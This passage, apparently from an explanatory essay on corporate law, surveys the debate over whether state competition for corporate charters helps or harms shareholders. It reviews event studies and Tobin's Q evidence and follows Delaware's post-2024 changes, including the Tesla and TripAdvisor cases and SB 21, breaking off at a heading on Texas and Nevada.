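Delaware had no strong rivals when these papers appeared, even though about half of listed companies had charters elsewhere. Bebchuk and Hamdani show this in *Vigorous Race or Leisurely Walk* (2002), using data on 6,530 listed companies, excluding financial firms, at the end of 1999. Of these, 3,771 (58%) had Delaware charters. Of the 2,759 others, 2,110 (76%) had simply incorporated in the state where they had their headquarters.

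Of the 4,393 companies that incorporated outside their home state, 85% chose Delaware, 4% Nevada and 2% New York. California kept 273 of the 1,254 companies based there and attracted only ten from elsewhere. In practice, a company chooses between its home state and Delaware, and Bebchuk and Hamdani conclude that there is no national market in which fifty states compete for each company.

Delaware's lead was also growing. Among companies that went public before 1991, 63% had charters outside their home state, compared with 75% of those that went public between 1996 and 2000. Bebchuk and Hamdani suggest that Delaware gained because companies became less attached to their home states, and not necessarily because its law became more attractive. The figures fit either explanation, because better Delaware law would also lead more companies to charter outside their home states.

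Delaware's profits ought to tempt other small states, but Bebchuk and Hamdani think none has made a serious attempt to compete because it would fail. Companies value Delaware's court and the familiarity of its law much more than a saving of at most $150,000 a year. If a rival found a better rule, Delaware could copy it before many companies had moved. The rival would also have to please managers, because shareholders cannot start a move themselves.

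Kahan and Kamar doubt that these obstacles are high enough to explain why other states don't compete with Delaware. A state could adopt Delaware's statute, tell its judges to follow Delaware precedents, hire one respected judge and charge less. Kahan and Kamar estimate Delaware's profits from listed companies at about $500 million a year, so even modest success would repay the cost. They think politics is a large part of the explanation, because legislators gain little from a project that may take ten years to pay off, and a court without juries would meet opposition.

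Under Bebchuk and Hamdani's explanation, only a large economic change would give Delaware a serious rival. Kahan and Kamar, however, thought an ambitious governor might one day revise a state's corporate law, set up a specialist court and compete for Delaware's business. Texas's recent campaign for charters fits Kahan and Kamar's explanation better.

### Whose wishes shape Delaware's law

If Delaware has had few serious rivals, it may have had some freedom to please people other than the companies that pay it. Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in *Toward an Interest-Group Theory of Delaware Corporate Law* (1987) that the state's lawyers have the most influence over its corporate law. Those lawyers earn fees from advice and lawsuits, so Macey and Miller predicted that Delaware law would create more legal work than it would if the state sought only franchise tax revenue.

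Several features of Delaware's law fit that prediction. According to Kahan, the legislature adopts the state bar's changes to the corporation statute without debate or amendment. Many important rules are broad standards, such as whether a deal was fair, and people often need a lawyer to interpret them and a court to apply them. Delaware also bans charters that shut fiduciary claims out of its courts, which keeps some of the legal work in the state.

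But broad standards are weak evidence for the theory, because Delaware also benefits from them in another way. Ehud Kamar has argued that they make its law harder to copy, since another state would need equally expert judges to apply them. Lawyers seeking more litigation would also not have wanted the clause that excuses careless directors, because it removed a source of lawsuits. Romano adds that corporation statutes are fairly easy to understand, unlike the federal tax code. Lawyers evidently influence the form of Delaware's law, but they cannot raise its cost very far without losing the companies that provide their work.

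Mark Roe argued in *Delaware's Competition* (2003) that Delaware's main rival is the federal government. Congress can replace state corporate law at any time, and has already made rules on insider trading and company loans to officers. In Roe's view, Delaware either stays within limits that federal authorities will accept or loses control of the subject. If he is right, Delaware should change course when federal authorities object, and federal law should take over where Delaware does not.

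Delaware's 1988 takeover statute is hard to explain under Roe's theory. According to Romano, officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission told the legislature that they opposed the bill and that federal law would override it, but Delaware passed it anyway. Witnesses and newspapers mostly discussed other states' takeover laws and the risk that companies would leave. Only one Delaware lawyer raised the federal threat, late in the process. Romano also objects that Roe's theory is untestable, because whenever Congress does nothing he can infer that it was satisfied. Her objection is fair for any single period in which Congress did not act, though a theory about threats is always hard to test when the threat works.

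Kahan and Edward Rock take a more limited view, which fits the record better. They argue that Congress threatens Delaware mainly after scandals or crises, when politicians can win votes by acting against companies. At other times, federal inertia protects the state. Delaware reduces the threat by leaving its most controversial questions to expert judges, whose decisions look less political than statutes. Bebchuk and Hamdani likewise think that fear of Congress deters only large departures from shareholders' interests.

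Romano treats companies as buyers of law and Delaware as a seller that depends on them. She predicts that Delaware will update its law quickly and that companies will move there when they need something it offers. She studied more than 500 moves by listed companies between 1960 and 1982. Nearly three quarters accompanied a share offering, a programme of acquisitions or the adoption of takeover defences, and over 85% of these went to Delaware. All three activities make shareholder lawsuits more likely, so well-developed case law is worth more to companies planning them. Most of the companies that moved to save tax were leaving Delaware, some for savings as small as $2,000 a year.

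Romano's account best explains Delaware's routine lawmaking, including its yearly revisions and its attention to other states' statutes. The other two accounts add the roles of lawyers, who decide how companies' wishes become law, and of Congress, which limits how far Delaware can go in a crisis. None of this shows whether those wishes are the shareholders' or the managers', because managers and their lawyers present them to the state.

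### Different states for different companies

Companies want different things from corporate law. As Kahan points out, managers who own few shares want protection against takeovers and shareholder revolts. Managers who are also controlling shareholders have little to fear from either, and care more about lawsuits over their own deals with the company. A state can therefore attract some companies without offering law that is better for all of them.

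Michal Barzuza argued in *Market Segmentation* (2012) that Nevada competed for charters by offering managers protection from liability. Nevada's statute went further than Delaware's by protecting directors and officers without any charter clause, even from many claims of disloyalty, unless they committed intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Nevada also gave itself a financial reason to compete. According to Kahan, it raised its maximum annual charge from $85 to $11,100 in 2003, and it now has about 6–7% of the companies that incorporate outside their home state.

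Barzuza argues that Delaware attracts companies that want expert courts and a large body of precedent, while Nevada attracts companies whose managers want to avoid being sued. She regards Nevada's law as harmful to shareholders. Larry Ribstein offered a more favourable explanation of Nevada's appeal. He argued that a small company may face lawsuits that cost more to defend than they could recover for shareholders, so its owners may also prefer a state that restricts such suits. Both explanations predict that companies will choose Nevada, so the fact that they do is not evidence for one over the other.

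A company may also keep its charter in its home state because it has influence there. Bebchuk and Hamdani report that large companies are more likely to keep a local charter if they are based in a small state, where they matter more to politicians. Takeover statutes passed for a single local company are one result of this influence. A company may hope that a local charter will earn it goodwill on matters unrelated to corporate law.

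Habit and advice also affect the choice of state. Kahan describes work by Robert Anderson, who found that private companies' choice depends heavily on their law firm. National firms tended to recommend Delaware, and local firms the home state. Brian Broughman, Jesse Fried and Darian Ibrahim found that venture-funded start-ups with more out-of-state investors were more likely to choose Delaware. They found no sign that the quality of a state's courts affected the decision. Many start-ups may therefore choose Delaware because their investors already know its law, without comparing it with other states.

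### Strong competition and good law

Kahan separates how hard states compete from whether companies choose law that is good for shareholders. Companies can choose between good and bad law even if no state is trying to attract them, as long as the states' laws differ. Harder competition between states would hurt shareholders if Cary is right about how companies choose, and help them if Winter is right.

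Scholars who agree that competition is weak draw different conclusions from it. Kahan and Kamar argue that local politics makes other states' law too favourable to managers, so Delaware can attract companies without doing much better. On this view, stronger rivals would improve shareholders' position. Bebchuk and Hamdani argue that, without strong competition, Delaware's lead in charters does not show that its law is efficient. They think this strengthens the case for Bebchuk's optional federal charter and for letting shareholders initiate reincorporation.

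Long-run changes in the law do not settle the question either. Brian Cheffins, Steven Bank and Harwell Wells, whose study Kahan describes, used three indexes to score shareholders' rights since 1899 under Delaware law, Illinois law and the Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many states adopt. Two of the indexes fell modestly and the third showed a mixed trend. If competition had been eroding shareholders' rights, we would expect a steeper fall in Delaware, but the pattern was similar in Illinois, which made little effort to attract charters, and in the Model Act, whose drafters did not issue charters.

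## Studies of share prices and company value before 2024

If Cary is right, a company's shares should fall when it moves to Delaware, and if Winter is right, they should rise. Around 1980, researchers began to test this by measuring how share prices changed around the time of reincorporations and new statutes. They later compared the value of Delaware companies with that of similar companies chartered elsewhere.

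### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share price movement came from one piece of news. The researcher first finds the day when investors learned the news. For a reincorporation, this is usually the day the company mails its proxy statement, the document that asks shareholders to vote on the move. The researcher then uses earlier prices to estimate how the company's shares normally move with the market. Whatever this pattern cannot explain is the abnormal return:

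abnormal return = *R* − (α + β × *M*)

*R* is the company's actual return on the day and *M* is the market's. The part in brackets is the return the model predicts. α is the expected return when the market does not move, and β is the percentage by which the shares usually move when the market moves 1%.

Suppose that α is zero and β is 1.2 for a company that announces a move to Delaware.

| Day | Market return | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
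|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the announcement | +0.50% | +0.60% | +0.40% | −0.20% |
| Announcement | −1.00% | −1.20% | +0.30% | +1.50% |
| After the announcement | +0.25% | +0.30% | +0.30% | 0.00% |

The abnormal returns add up to 1.3%. If the company was worth $2 billion, investors seem to have valued the move at about $26 million.

One company's result means little, because shares move for many reasons that the model leaves out. If those other movements are typically 2% a day, they come to about 3.5% over three days (2% × √3), which is much larger than a gain of 1.3%. Averaging over 100 companies that moved at different times reduces this noise to about 0.35%, so a gain of 1.3% is easy to detect. Over two years of trading, the noise is about 4.5% even with 100 companies, so the same gain would be undetectable. Short windows are therefore much more informative, provided that the researcher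 has the right date.

The method, like Winter's argument, assumes that investors understand the news and act on it. If investors misjudge legal terms, as Bebchuk suspects, the abnormal return will reflect their mistake.

### Share prices when companies moved

Romano counts eight event studies of reincorporation, all of which found positive abnormal returns, with an average gain of 1.28%. In five of them the result was statistically significant, meaning too large to attribute to chance, though in one of the five only for a subsample. Two more met only a looser standard, under which chance alone would produce such a result about one time in ten.

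The eighth study, by Peter Dodd and Richard Leftwich (1980), was the earliest. They had only monthly prices, and found significant gains over the two years before companies moved. Investors could hardly have been reacting to the move that early, because most of them had not heard about it. It is more likely that companies tend to move after they have done well. The result counts against the idea that failing managers moved their companies to Delaware to protect themselves, but it provides little evidence about the value of Delaware law.

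Most of the moves in Romano's 1985 study accompanied some other project, so a rise in the share price might have reflected the project instead of the law. She sorted the moves by project and found no significant difference in abnormal returns between the groups. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because each group is smaller than the whole sample, which makes a real difference between them harder to detect.

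Randall Heron and Wilbur Lewellen (1998) found that share-price reactions differed according to companies' reasons for changing their state of incorporation. According to SMU Cox Corporate Governance Initiative's *Corporate Law History* (2026), they measured returns when the move was announced and when shareholders met to vote on it. Shares rose for companies that moved to limit their directors' liability and fell for companies that adopted takeover defences as they moved. This is close to what Bebchuk's theory predicts, since he expects competition between states to fail where the law obstructs takeovers.

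Romano objects that the fall was significant only on the date of the meeting. By then investors had known about the plan for weeks, and they learned little from the vote because shareholders rarely oppose these proposals. Her own study and one by Jeffry Netter and Annette Poulsen (1989) found gains for defensive moves that were too small to distinguish from zero. Her objection is a good one, and it leaves the effect of defensive moves uncertain.

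### The objections of Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell

Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Allen Ferrell reviewed this research in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?* (2002). They called the reported gains modest and argued that even a reliable gain would not show that competition gives shareholders good law.

Romano disputes the word "modest". When companies announce capital spending, joint ventures, new products or acquisitions, their shares typically move by less than 1%. By that standard, 1.28% is a good return on some legal fees and a higher franchise tax. But it is small compared with the harm Cary described, and small enough that a slight bias in the studies could account for much of it.

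The studies may be biased because companies that move differ from companies that stay. Suppose that three companies in ten plan acquisitions and would gain from Delaware's case law, while the other seven would gain nothing. If only the three move, their average gain doesn't show how Delaware law would affect the others. Romano replies that an event study compares each company with its own normal returns, so differences between movers and stayers cannot distort the result. She is right about the companies that moved, but the studies leave out companies whose managers blocked a move that shareholders would have liked, and these companies matter most to Cary's argument.

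Kahan adds that the studies provide no direct evidence about where companies incorporate before they go public. They also don't separate companies with a controlling shareholder, who may be able to approve the move alone, from other companies.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell also argued that reincorporations coincide with other news. The main reply is Romano's comparison of those made for different purposes. This comparison accounts for projects the company disclosed, but a proposal to reincorporate may also lead investors to expect plans the company has not yet announced.

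The critics' most important objection is that a gain over the home state's law does not show that the new state's law is good. Suppose a company is worth $100 million under its home state's law. State A's law would raise its value to $105 million but make its managers easier to replace. State B's law would raise it to $101 million and protect them. The managers propose State B, and shareholders agree because $101 million is more than $100 million. An event study records the 1% gain but not the additional $4 million that shareholders would have gained if they had been able to choose State A themselves.

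Kahan calls this process a "crawl upwards". Shareholders have to approve every move, so each one benefits them a little, but managers still pick the state that suits them best. We would expect a gain of about 1% if Winter were right and the states' laws differed only slightly, but also if managers dominated the choice and shareholders' votes limited how far they could favor themselves.

Delaware's popularity can also benefit a company, whatever the quality of the state's law, because investors and lawyers already know that law. Kahan describes Sarath Sanga's attempt to separate the effect of popularity from the effect of better law. After several legal shocks in 1985 and 1986, Delaware's share of incorporations jumped and then kept growing. Sanga treated the jump as a response to better law and the later growth as a result of popularity, and attributed most of the total increase to popularity.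 Kahan points out that the jump may also partly reflect popularity, if companies foresaw the growth, and that later court decisions may have contributed to the growth. Still, he thinks the result fits Winter's view better than Cary's, because familiar law mostly benefits shareholders.

Romano's broader reply is that critics compare state competition with an ideal that no legislature would produce. She judges a state's law by its net effect on investors and by whether a realistic alternative, such as federal corporate law, would do better. That is a fair argument against replacing state law, but a 1% gain does not show that competition produces the best law for shareholders.

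### A test using mergers

Anderson and Manns (2015), in *The Delaware Delusion*, tried to avoid these problems by studying mergers. When a Delaware company buys and absorbs an Ohio company, the Ohio company's assets come under Delaware law, and when the Ohio company is the buyer, the Delaware company's assets come under Ohio law. If Delaware law adds value, the first kind of merger should produce better returns than the second, other things being equal.

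Anderson and Manns found no statistically detectable difference for the buyers, the companies they bought, or the two combined. They concluded that Delaware adds no value compared with other states, and that companies are therefore racing neither to the top nor to the bottom.

The test has an advantage, because companies usually merge for commercial reasons and the change of law is a side effect. But it may miss a small effect. If a company worth $10 billion buys one worth $1 billion, and better law adds 1% to the value of the smaller company, the gain is $10 million, or less than 0.1% of the combined value. Investors' opinions about the price and business logic of the deal usually move the shares much more. The study is therefore good evidence against a large Delaware effect in either direction, but weaker evidence against an effect of 1%.

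### Laws that took effect without a shareholder vote

Shareholders can vote against a reincorporation, but they have no vote on a statute. If shareholder approval is what restrains managers, studies should find that new statutes harm shareholders more than reincorporations do. Takeover statutes are the obvious place to test this.

Statutes are harder to study. A bill becomes law in stages, and investors may expect it to pass long before it does, so researchers usually add up the abnormal returns on several dates, such as the bill's introduction, its approval by a committee and the final votes. A statute also affects every company in the state on the same day, so unrelated local news can move all their shares together, and averaging over many companies removes less of the noise. The same difficulties affect studies of SB 21, the statute Delaware passed in 2025.

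Romano considers Jonathan Karpoff and Paul Malatesta's 1989 study the most comprehensive of these. It covered forty takeover statutes in 26 states and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.4%. The fall was significant only around the first newspaper reports of a bill, not around the legislature's decisions. Separate estimates for Delaware's 1988 takeover statute showed no significant effect or, for some samples and dates, a gain.

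Pennsylvania's 1990 law produced the clearest losses. Its "disgorgement" rule could require someone who had sought control of a company, and soon afterwards sold their shares at a profit, to hand that profit to the company. Bidders often buy some shares before making an offer, partly to profit if a rival outbids them. Without that profit, a failed bid costs more, so fewer people will try. According to Romano, every event study of the law found a significant fall in share prices.

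Institutional investors then pressed Pennsylvania companies to opt out of the law, which one of its clauses allowed, and most of the listed companies did. Hardly any other states copied the law. Romano sees this as an example of Winter's mechanism, in which capital markets limit how far a state can go. That is persuasive for a law this extreme, where investors could see the damage and companies could easily opt out. But capital markets did not stop the legislature from passing the law, and shareholders had to rely on managers to opt out.

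States do not seem to have lost many companies because of bad takeover law. Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms' Decisions Where to Incorporate*, estimate that adopting the standard takeover statutes raised the share of local companies a state retained from 23% to 49%. They found no evidence that companies avoided the three states whose statutes critics considered most harmful: Pennsylvania, Ohio and Massachusetts. Part of the reason may be that Pennsylvania let companies opt out, so they could avoid its statute without leaving.

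Bebchuk and Cohen's correlation does not establish that managers chose states for their takeover statutes, because other researchers got different results. Romano describes a study by Guhan Subramanian that also found that takeover statutes helped states keep companies, but that the three states with the harshest statutes kept fewer. Kahan used the same data as Bebchuk and Cohen and added measures of how flexible each state's law was and how highly lawyers rated its courts. States that scored well on these measures kept more companies, and takeover statutes no longer made a significant difference. Eldar and Magnolfi found that existing listed companies tended to avoid states with strong takeover protection.

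Kahan also doubts that the statutes matter much, because a board can block most hostile bids with a poison pill. The 0.4% in the price studies therefore measures only the effect of adding a statute to the defences that companies already had or expected to have. The total cost of takeover defences to shareholders could be much larger.

It could also be smaller, or even negative. In 1990 Massachusetts required its companies to have staggered boards, in which only some of the directors face election each year, so a bidder usually needs two annual elections to win control. Romano lists this law among those that event studies found harmful. But *Can Staggered Boards Improve Value?*, by Daines, Li and Wang, found that companies subject to the law later rose in value relative to their assets, invested more and obtained more patents. Managers safer from a takeover may have been more willing to invest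 in projects that took years to pay off. Investors may have been wrong about the law in 1990, or the later gains may have had other causes. In either case, the first price reaction is not a reliable guide to a law's long-run effect.

Delaware's 1986 law on directors' liability, passed in response to *Van Gorkom*, had no clear effect on share prices. According to Romano, three event studies of the statute found no significant effect. The law allowed but did not require companies to adopt a clause excusing directors from damages, so five more studies looked at companies that adopted one, with mixed results. Only one found a significant loss, over a single seven-day window. Shareholders approved these clauses by large majorities, and institutional investors who campaigned against takeover defences have not campaigned against them.

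### Comparing companies by Tobin's Q

Event studies cover companies on the day something changes. Researchers compared the Tobin's Q of Delaware companies with that of other companies to find out whether Delaware companies are worth more in general. A company that investors value at $1.2 billion, with assets that would cost $800 million to replace, has a Q of 1.5. The extra $400 million reflects what investors think the company can do with those assets, and it should be higher if good law stops managers from wasting or taking the profits.

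Delaware companies differ from others in many ways besides their charters, so researchers estimate an equation of roughly this form:

*Q* = *a* + *d* × Delaware + (effects of size, industry, profitability and so on) + unexplained remainder

"Delaware" is 1 for a Delaware company and 0 for any other. The estimate of *d* is the difference in Q between the two groups after controlling for the other factors in the equation.

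Robert Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, found that Delaware companies had a Q about 5% higher than similar companies elsewhere, which would be worth $60 million for the company above. The difference was significant in 12 of the 16 years he studied, from 1981 to 1996, and also held among companies that had never moved. Delaware companies were also more likely to receive takeover bids, and Daines suggested that investors paid more for their shares partly because they hoped to sell to a bidder at a high price.

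Subramanian's *The Disappearing Delaware Effect* cast doubt on how general this finding was. The 2002 working paper estimated the difference at 2–3% for 1991 to 1996 and found no significant difference after that. The 2004 version found the difference only among small companies. Larger companies, which made up 98% of the sample by size, showed no Delaware effect in any year from 1991 to 2002. Subramanian concluded that the benefit in the early 1990s was about a tenth of what Daines had estimated.

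If the effect was real and then disappeared, something must have changed in the mid-1990s. Subramanian suggested that Delaware's courts had by then made it clear that boards could refuse a bid, which removed an advantage Delaware had over other states. Managers were also receiving more of their pay in shares, so they had more to gain from accepting a good offer. Romano adds that other states may have caught up with Delaware's statute. She also suggests that the later years in Subramanian's data may have been a temporary exception, and points to work by Michal Barzuza and David Smith, who found a Delaware premium in data that probably ran from 1990 to 2011. But Barzuza and Smith pooled their years, so their result does not show when the premium existed.

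Anne Anderson, Jill Brown and Parveen Gupta summarise a later study in *How State Competition for Corporate Charters Has Changed the Delaware Effect* (2017). The study used 16 years of data on companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission. In the first version of the equation, Delaware companies again had a higher Q. The Delaware effect became negative when the researchers added fixed effects and included companies chartered abroad.

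Company fixed effects give each company its own baseline, which removes the influence of anything about it that stays the same, such as an unusually able founder or a valuable brand. The equation then compares each company with itself at other times, so the estimate of Delaware's effect comes mainly from companies that changed their legal home. If well-run companies tend to choose Delaware, a simple comparison will include their quality in the Delaware premium, and fixed effects will remove that part. The change in Anderson, Brown and Gupta's result suggests that this kind of selection matters, though Daines had reported that his result held after he controlled for unobserved differences between companies.

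The study does not show that Delaware law destroys value, because it changed the sample as well as the method. Companies chartered abroad often pay less US tax, and investors might value them more highly for that reason, whatever they think of Delaware's courts.

Other comparisons also give mixed results. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015), a summary of research on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports that investors demand a lower return from companies chartered in their home state, which implies that these companies have a higher value than those chartered in Delaware. The researchers doubt that corporate law explains the whole difference, since local favouritism and geography may contribute. Rhee (2023) asks whether investors can expect to pay a premium for Delaware law or to make money by trading on it. From a study of 413 large companies between 2015 and 2019, he concludes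 that Delaware law has at most a marginal effect on value.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell argued in 2002 that Tobin's Q was an unreliable guide to the value of corporate law, and Robert Bartlett and Frank Partnoy developed this criticism in 2020. Nobody can observe what it would cost to replace all of a company's assets, so researchers generally use their book value instead. But book value leaves out much of the value of software, research and brands that a company has developed itself. A software company can therefore have a high Q simply because its most valuable assets are missing from its books. If Delaware has more companies like this, and a study's controls do not fully account for the difference, those companies will seem to benefit from Delaware law.

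Even a finding of no difference is hard to interpret. Romano points out that if every company had chosen the state that suited it best, Delaware companies would be worth no more than similar companies elsewhere. Finding no difference could therefore mean either that the market for charters was working well or that corporate law does not affect company value.

### Nevada

If weak liability harms shareholders, the harm should be visible in Nevada, whose law protects managers more strongly than Delaware's.

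Barzuza and Smith found that Nevada companies had to correct their published accounts more often than companies elsewhere, even compared with Delaware companies of similar size, age and profitability. Corrections usually cause a sharp fall in the share price, yet Nevada companies did not have a significantly lower Q than companies in other states. *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?* (Eldar, 2017) cites a study by Kate Litvak that found Nevada companies had a higher Q than companies in any other state, including Delaware. According to the SMU Cox history, Eldar's own event study of moves to Nevada between 1996 and 2013 found small gains for some companies, mainly small and closely held ones.

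Ribstein's explanation, that small companies gain by avoiding costly lawsuits, would fit the share prices. He also argued that such companies cannot afford elaborate accounting controls, which would explain the corrections. The evidence fits his view at least as well as Barzuza's, but it comes mostly from small companies, so we can infer little from it about a large company whose controller wants to avoid lawsuits over deals worth billions of dollars.

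### How large the effect is

The best estimate for companies that moved is a gain of about 1%. Daines's 5% now looks too high as a general figure, and the evidence for large companies since the mid-1990s is consistent with no Delaware effect. Typical takeover statutes seem to have cost shareholders less than 1%, though Pennsylvania's was an exception.

These figures rule out the most alarming version of Cary's argument, in which managers routinely reincorporate companies in Delaware at great cost to shareholders. Kahan doubts that anyone seriously held that view. He calls the evidence on the more moderate versions "almost necessarily inconclusive", because Winter's followers accept that managers sometimes obtain laws that harm shareholders, and Bebchuk accepts that this happens only when the harm is not too large.

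Small effects also create a problem for Winter's theory, because hardly any bidder will launch a takeover to recover 1% of a large company's value. If the choice of state has so little effect on value, a bad choice does limited damage, but managers are also under little pressure to choose well.

Evidence from first share sales is no more decisive, although Winter's argument should be strongest there. Kahan describes a study by Daines and Michael Klausner of companies going public. About 43% had staggered boards, and only 6% had shares with unequal votes. Founders may have avoided unequal votes because investors would have paid less for the shares. But companies backed by venture capital funds, which have good reason to want a high price, were as likely as others to have staggered boards. Either investors did not mind this milder protection against takeovers or they did not take it into account.

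The evidence is most useful for deciding between the two sides when changes that shareholders approved are separated from those they did not. Share prices generally rose when companies changed their state of incorporation with shareholders' consent, and the clearest losses came from takeover statutes on which shareholders had no vote. This fits Bebchuk's view that the danger lies in particular kinds of law and in who chooses them. Delaware's takeover statute is a difficult exception for his view, because shareholders had no vote on it either and share prices did not clearly fall.

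## Delaware, Texas and Nevada since 2024

Since 2024, Texas and Nevada have rewritten their corporate law to attract Delaware's companies, and Delaware has changed its own law to keep them. The theories predict different results. If Winter is right, the states should offer law that investors like, and share prices should hold up or rise. If Bebchuk is right, they should favour the people who can move a company to another state, including controllers, even when other shareholders lose. Romano's theory predicts a quick response from Delaware because it depends on its companies. Macey and Miller's predicts that Delaware's lawyers will keep most of their work whatever else changes.

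### The Tesla, Moelis and TripAdvisor cases

In 2018, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give its chief executive, Elon Musk, options on about 12% of the company's shares if Tesla met a series of targets. It had met them all by January 2023. A shareholder sued over the plan, and on 30 January 2024 Kathaleen McCormick, chief judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, cancelled the whole award, then worth about $56 billion. Although Musk held only 21.9% of the shares, McCormick found that he had controlled the negotiations over his own pay, according to *Is “DExit” real?* by Hoggatt, Litowitz and Peppers. The defendants therefore had to prove that the plan was fair, and they failed.

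Musk urged companies never to incorporate in Delaware, and Tesla moved to Texas in June 2024. That month, shareholders with no personal interest in the award also voted, by a majority of their shares, to give it back to him. McCormick ruled in December that the vote had no legal effect, and awarded the plaintiff's lawyers $345 million.

The Delaware Supreme Court reinstated Musk's pay award on 19 December 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the court ruled only on the remedy and did not decide whether Musk had controlled the negotiations or whether the plan was fair. The court reinstated the award because cancelling all of it left Musk unpaid for six years of work, and the plaintiff had not proposed a workable alternative. The plaintiff got $1 in damages, and his lawyers got four times their normal fees, a total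 Tesla had put at $54 million.

The shareholders' vote is some evidence against Cary's side of the debate, because investors who could read the findings of a full trial still chose to pay Musk. They may have thought he was worth it, or feared that he would neglect Tesla if they refused.

In February 2024, the Court of Chancery also ruled against an agreement that required the board of the investment bank Moelis & Company to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before making many important decisions. A pension fund that held shares had sued, and the court held that the agreement took away too much of the power that Delaware's statute gives directors. The legislature responded within months by amending the statute. According to Hoggatt and colleagues, the 2024 amendments let a board hand some decisions to shareholders by contract and loosened the rules on merger agreements. The change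 benefited founders and large investors who use such agreements, and other shareholders had no vote on it.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling in January 2026 because the fund had sued too late. *Open for Business*, by the lawyers Bell, Kristy and colleagues, groups this decision with the Tesla appeal as steps that protect Delaware's reputation with business.

A third dispute was over the travel company TripAdvisor's April 2023 proposal to move from Delaware to Nevada. Greg Maffei controlled about 43% of the votes, and the SMU Corporate Governance Initiative's *Cross-firm empirical evidence* (2026) reports that the proposal passed with minimal support from anyone else. Shareholders sued, arguing that Nevada law would shield Maffei and the directors from lawsuits, a benefit other shareholders would not receive. The Court of Chancery held in February 2024 that the defendants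 would have to prove the move fair.

The Delaware Supreme Court disagreed in *Maffei v. Palkon* on 4 February 2025. It held that a possible reduction in future lawsuits was too speculative to count as a benefit. The business judgment rule therefore protects a decision to move, unless those in charge gain something more concrete, such as escape from a pending lawsuit.

This ruling most helped controlling shareholders who wanted to leave Delaware. A shareholder vote is the main protection against a harmful move, but it gives minority shareholders little protection when one person holds 43% of the votes. Cary's theory does not easily explain why a Delaware court would make it easier for companies to leave and pay their fees to another state. But a reputation for trapping companies could also have discouraged new ones from incorporating in Delaware.

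### What SB 21 changed

Legislators introduced SB 21 on 17 February 2025, thirteen days after *Maffei v. Palkon*, and it became law on 25 March. It passed with the two-thirds majority required for such amendments, according to the enacting words of the Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21*. According to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026), observers widely saw the bill as an effort to win back companies that were considering a move. Governor Matt Meyer had called for it to pass quickly.

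Suppose a controller owns 40% of a listed company and has it buy the controller's private business for $500 million, which is $100 million more than the business is worth. The controller gains $100 million as the seller and loses $40 million as a shareholder, for a net gain of $60 million. The other shareholders lose $60 million.

When a company makes a deal with its controlling shareholder, it can protect the minority shareholders by having a committee of independent directors negotiate the deal, by letting the minority vote on it, or both. In a 2024 case about the dating company Match Group, the Delaware Supreme Court held that a controller needed both safeguards to be protected by the business judgment rule, according to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*. SB 21 made either one sufficient, except when the controller is buying out the minority.

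| Safeguards used | Before SB 21 | After SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Defendants must prove the deal fair | Defendants must prove the deal fair |
| Independent committee only | Shareholders can win by proving the deal unfair | Deal protected |
| Minority vote only | Shareholders can win by proving the deal unfair | Deal protected |
| Both | Deal protected | Deal protected |

A committee and a vote guard against different problems, since directors on a committee may be too close to the controller and outside shareholders may not know enough to spot a bad price. In the example, a timid committee might accept $500 million. Before SB 21, the minority could have voted the deal down, or gone to court if the company had not held a vote. Now the company can skip the vote, and a shareholder who sues has to show that something was wrong with the committee. SB 21 also makes that harder to show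 by strengthening the presumption that directors are independent.

SB 21 also narrowed the definition of a controller. Someone who has less than half the votes and cannot elect most of the board now counts as a controller only if they hold at least a third of the votes and have the power to manage the company, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Amends DGCL Section 144 to Add Safe Harbors*. Musk's 21.9% would fall well short. Controllers no longer have to pay damages for carelessness. They get this protection automatically, while directors still need a charter clause, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025). The statute also restricts which company records shareholders can see, and shareholders often need those records to find out whether they have a case.

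The energy company Clearway, for example, regularly buys power plants and similar assets from its controller, with the approval of a committee of independent directors. Under SB 21 that approval protects the purchase, whereas before it only shifted the burden of proof to shareholders. A shareholder, Rutledge, challenged one of these purchases and argued that SB 21 was unconstitutional. A lawyer for Clearway said the case went to the core of the company's business model (Todd 2026, *Litigators of the Week*). The governor and the state of Delaware hired their own outside lawyers to defend the statute.

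The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21 on 27 February 2026. Rutledge had argued that the statute took away powers that the state constitution guarantees to the Court of Chancery and eliminated claims over deals made before it passed. Justice Traynor reasoned that the Court of Chancery still hears these cases, that the legislature may change the rules it applies, and that Rutledge had no vested right to the old rule, only "an anticipated continuance of the existing law" (quoted in Jenkins 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*).

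Controlling shareholders benefited most clearly from SB 21. A lawyer for shareholders told legislators that the bill would protect Meta's controller, Mark Zuckerberg, from liability that shareholders were already investigating. Lawyers who represent shareholders stood to lose fees, but the concern is reasonable because the bill affected past deals. Supporters replied that lawsuits had become excessive and that all shareholders would gain from having fewer.

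Delaware's lawyers lost some work to SB 21 but kept much of it. In 2025 the legislature also required companies to let shareholders bring certain claims in at least one Delaware court, which in effect bans compulsory arbitration of disputes under federal securities law. The state's bar council advised against capping the fees that courts award to shareholders' lawyers, according to Foley & Lardner's *DExit One Year Later*. This fits Macey and Miller's theory, but public court cases also produce the precedents that companies value, so the ban on arbitration may serve companies as well. Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has criticised Delaware over both lawsuits and arbitration, and the state has not yet yielded on either.

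### What Texas and Nevada offer

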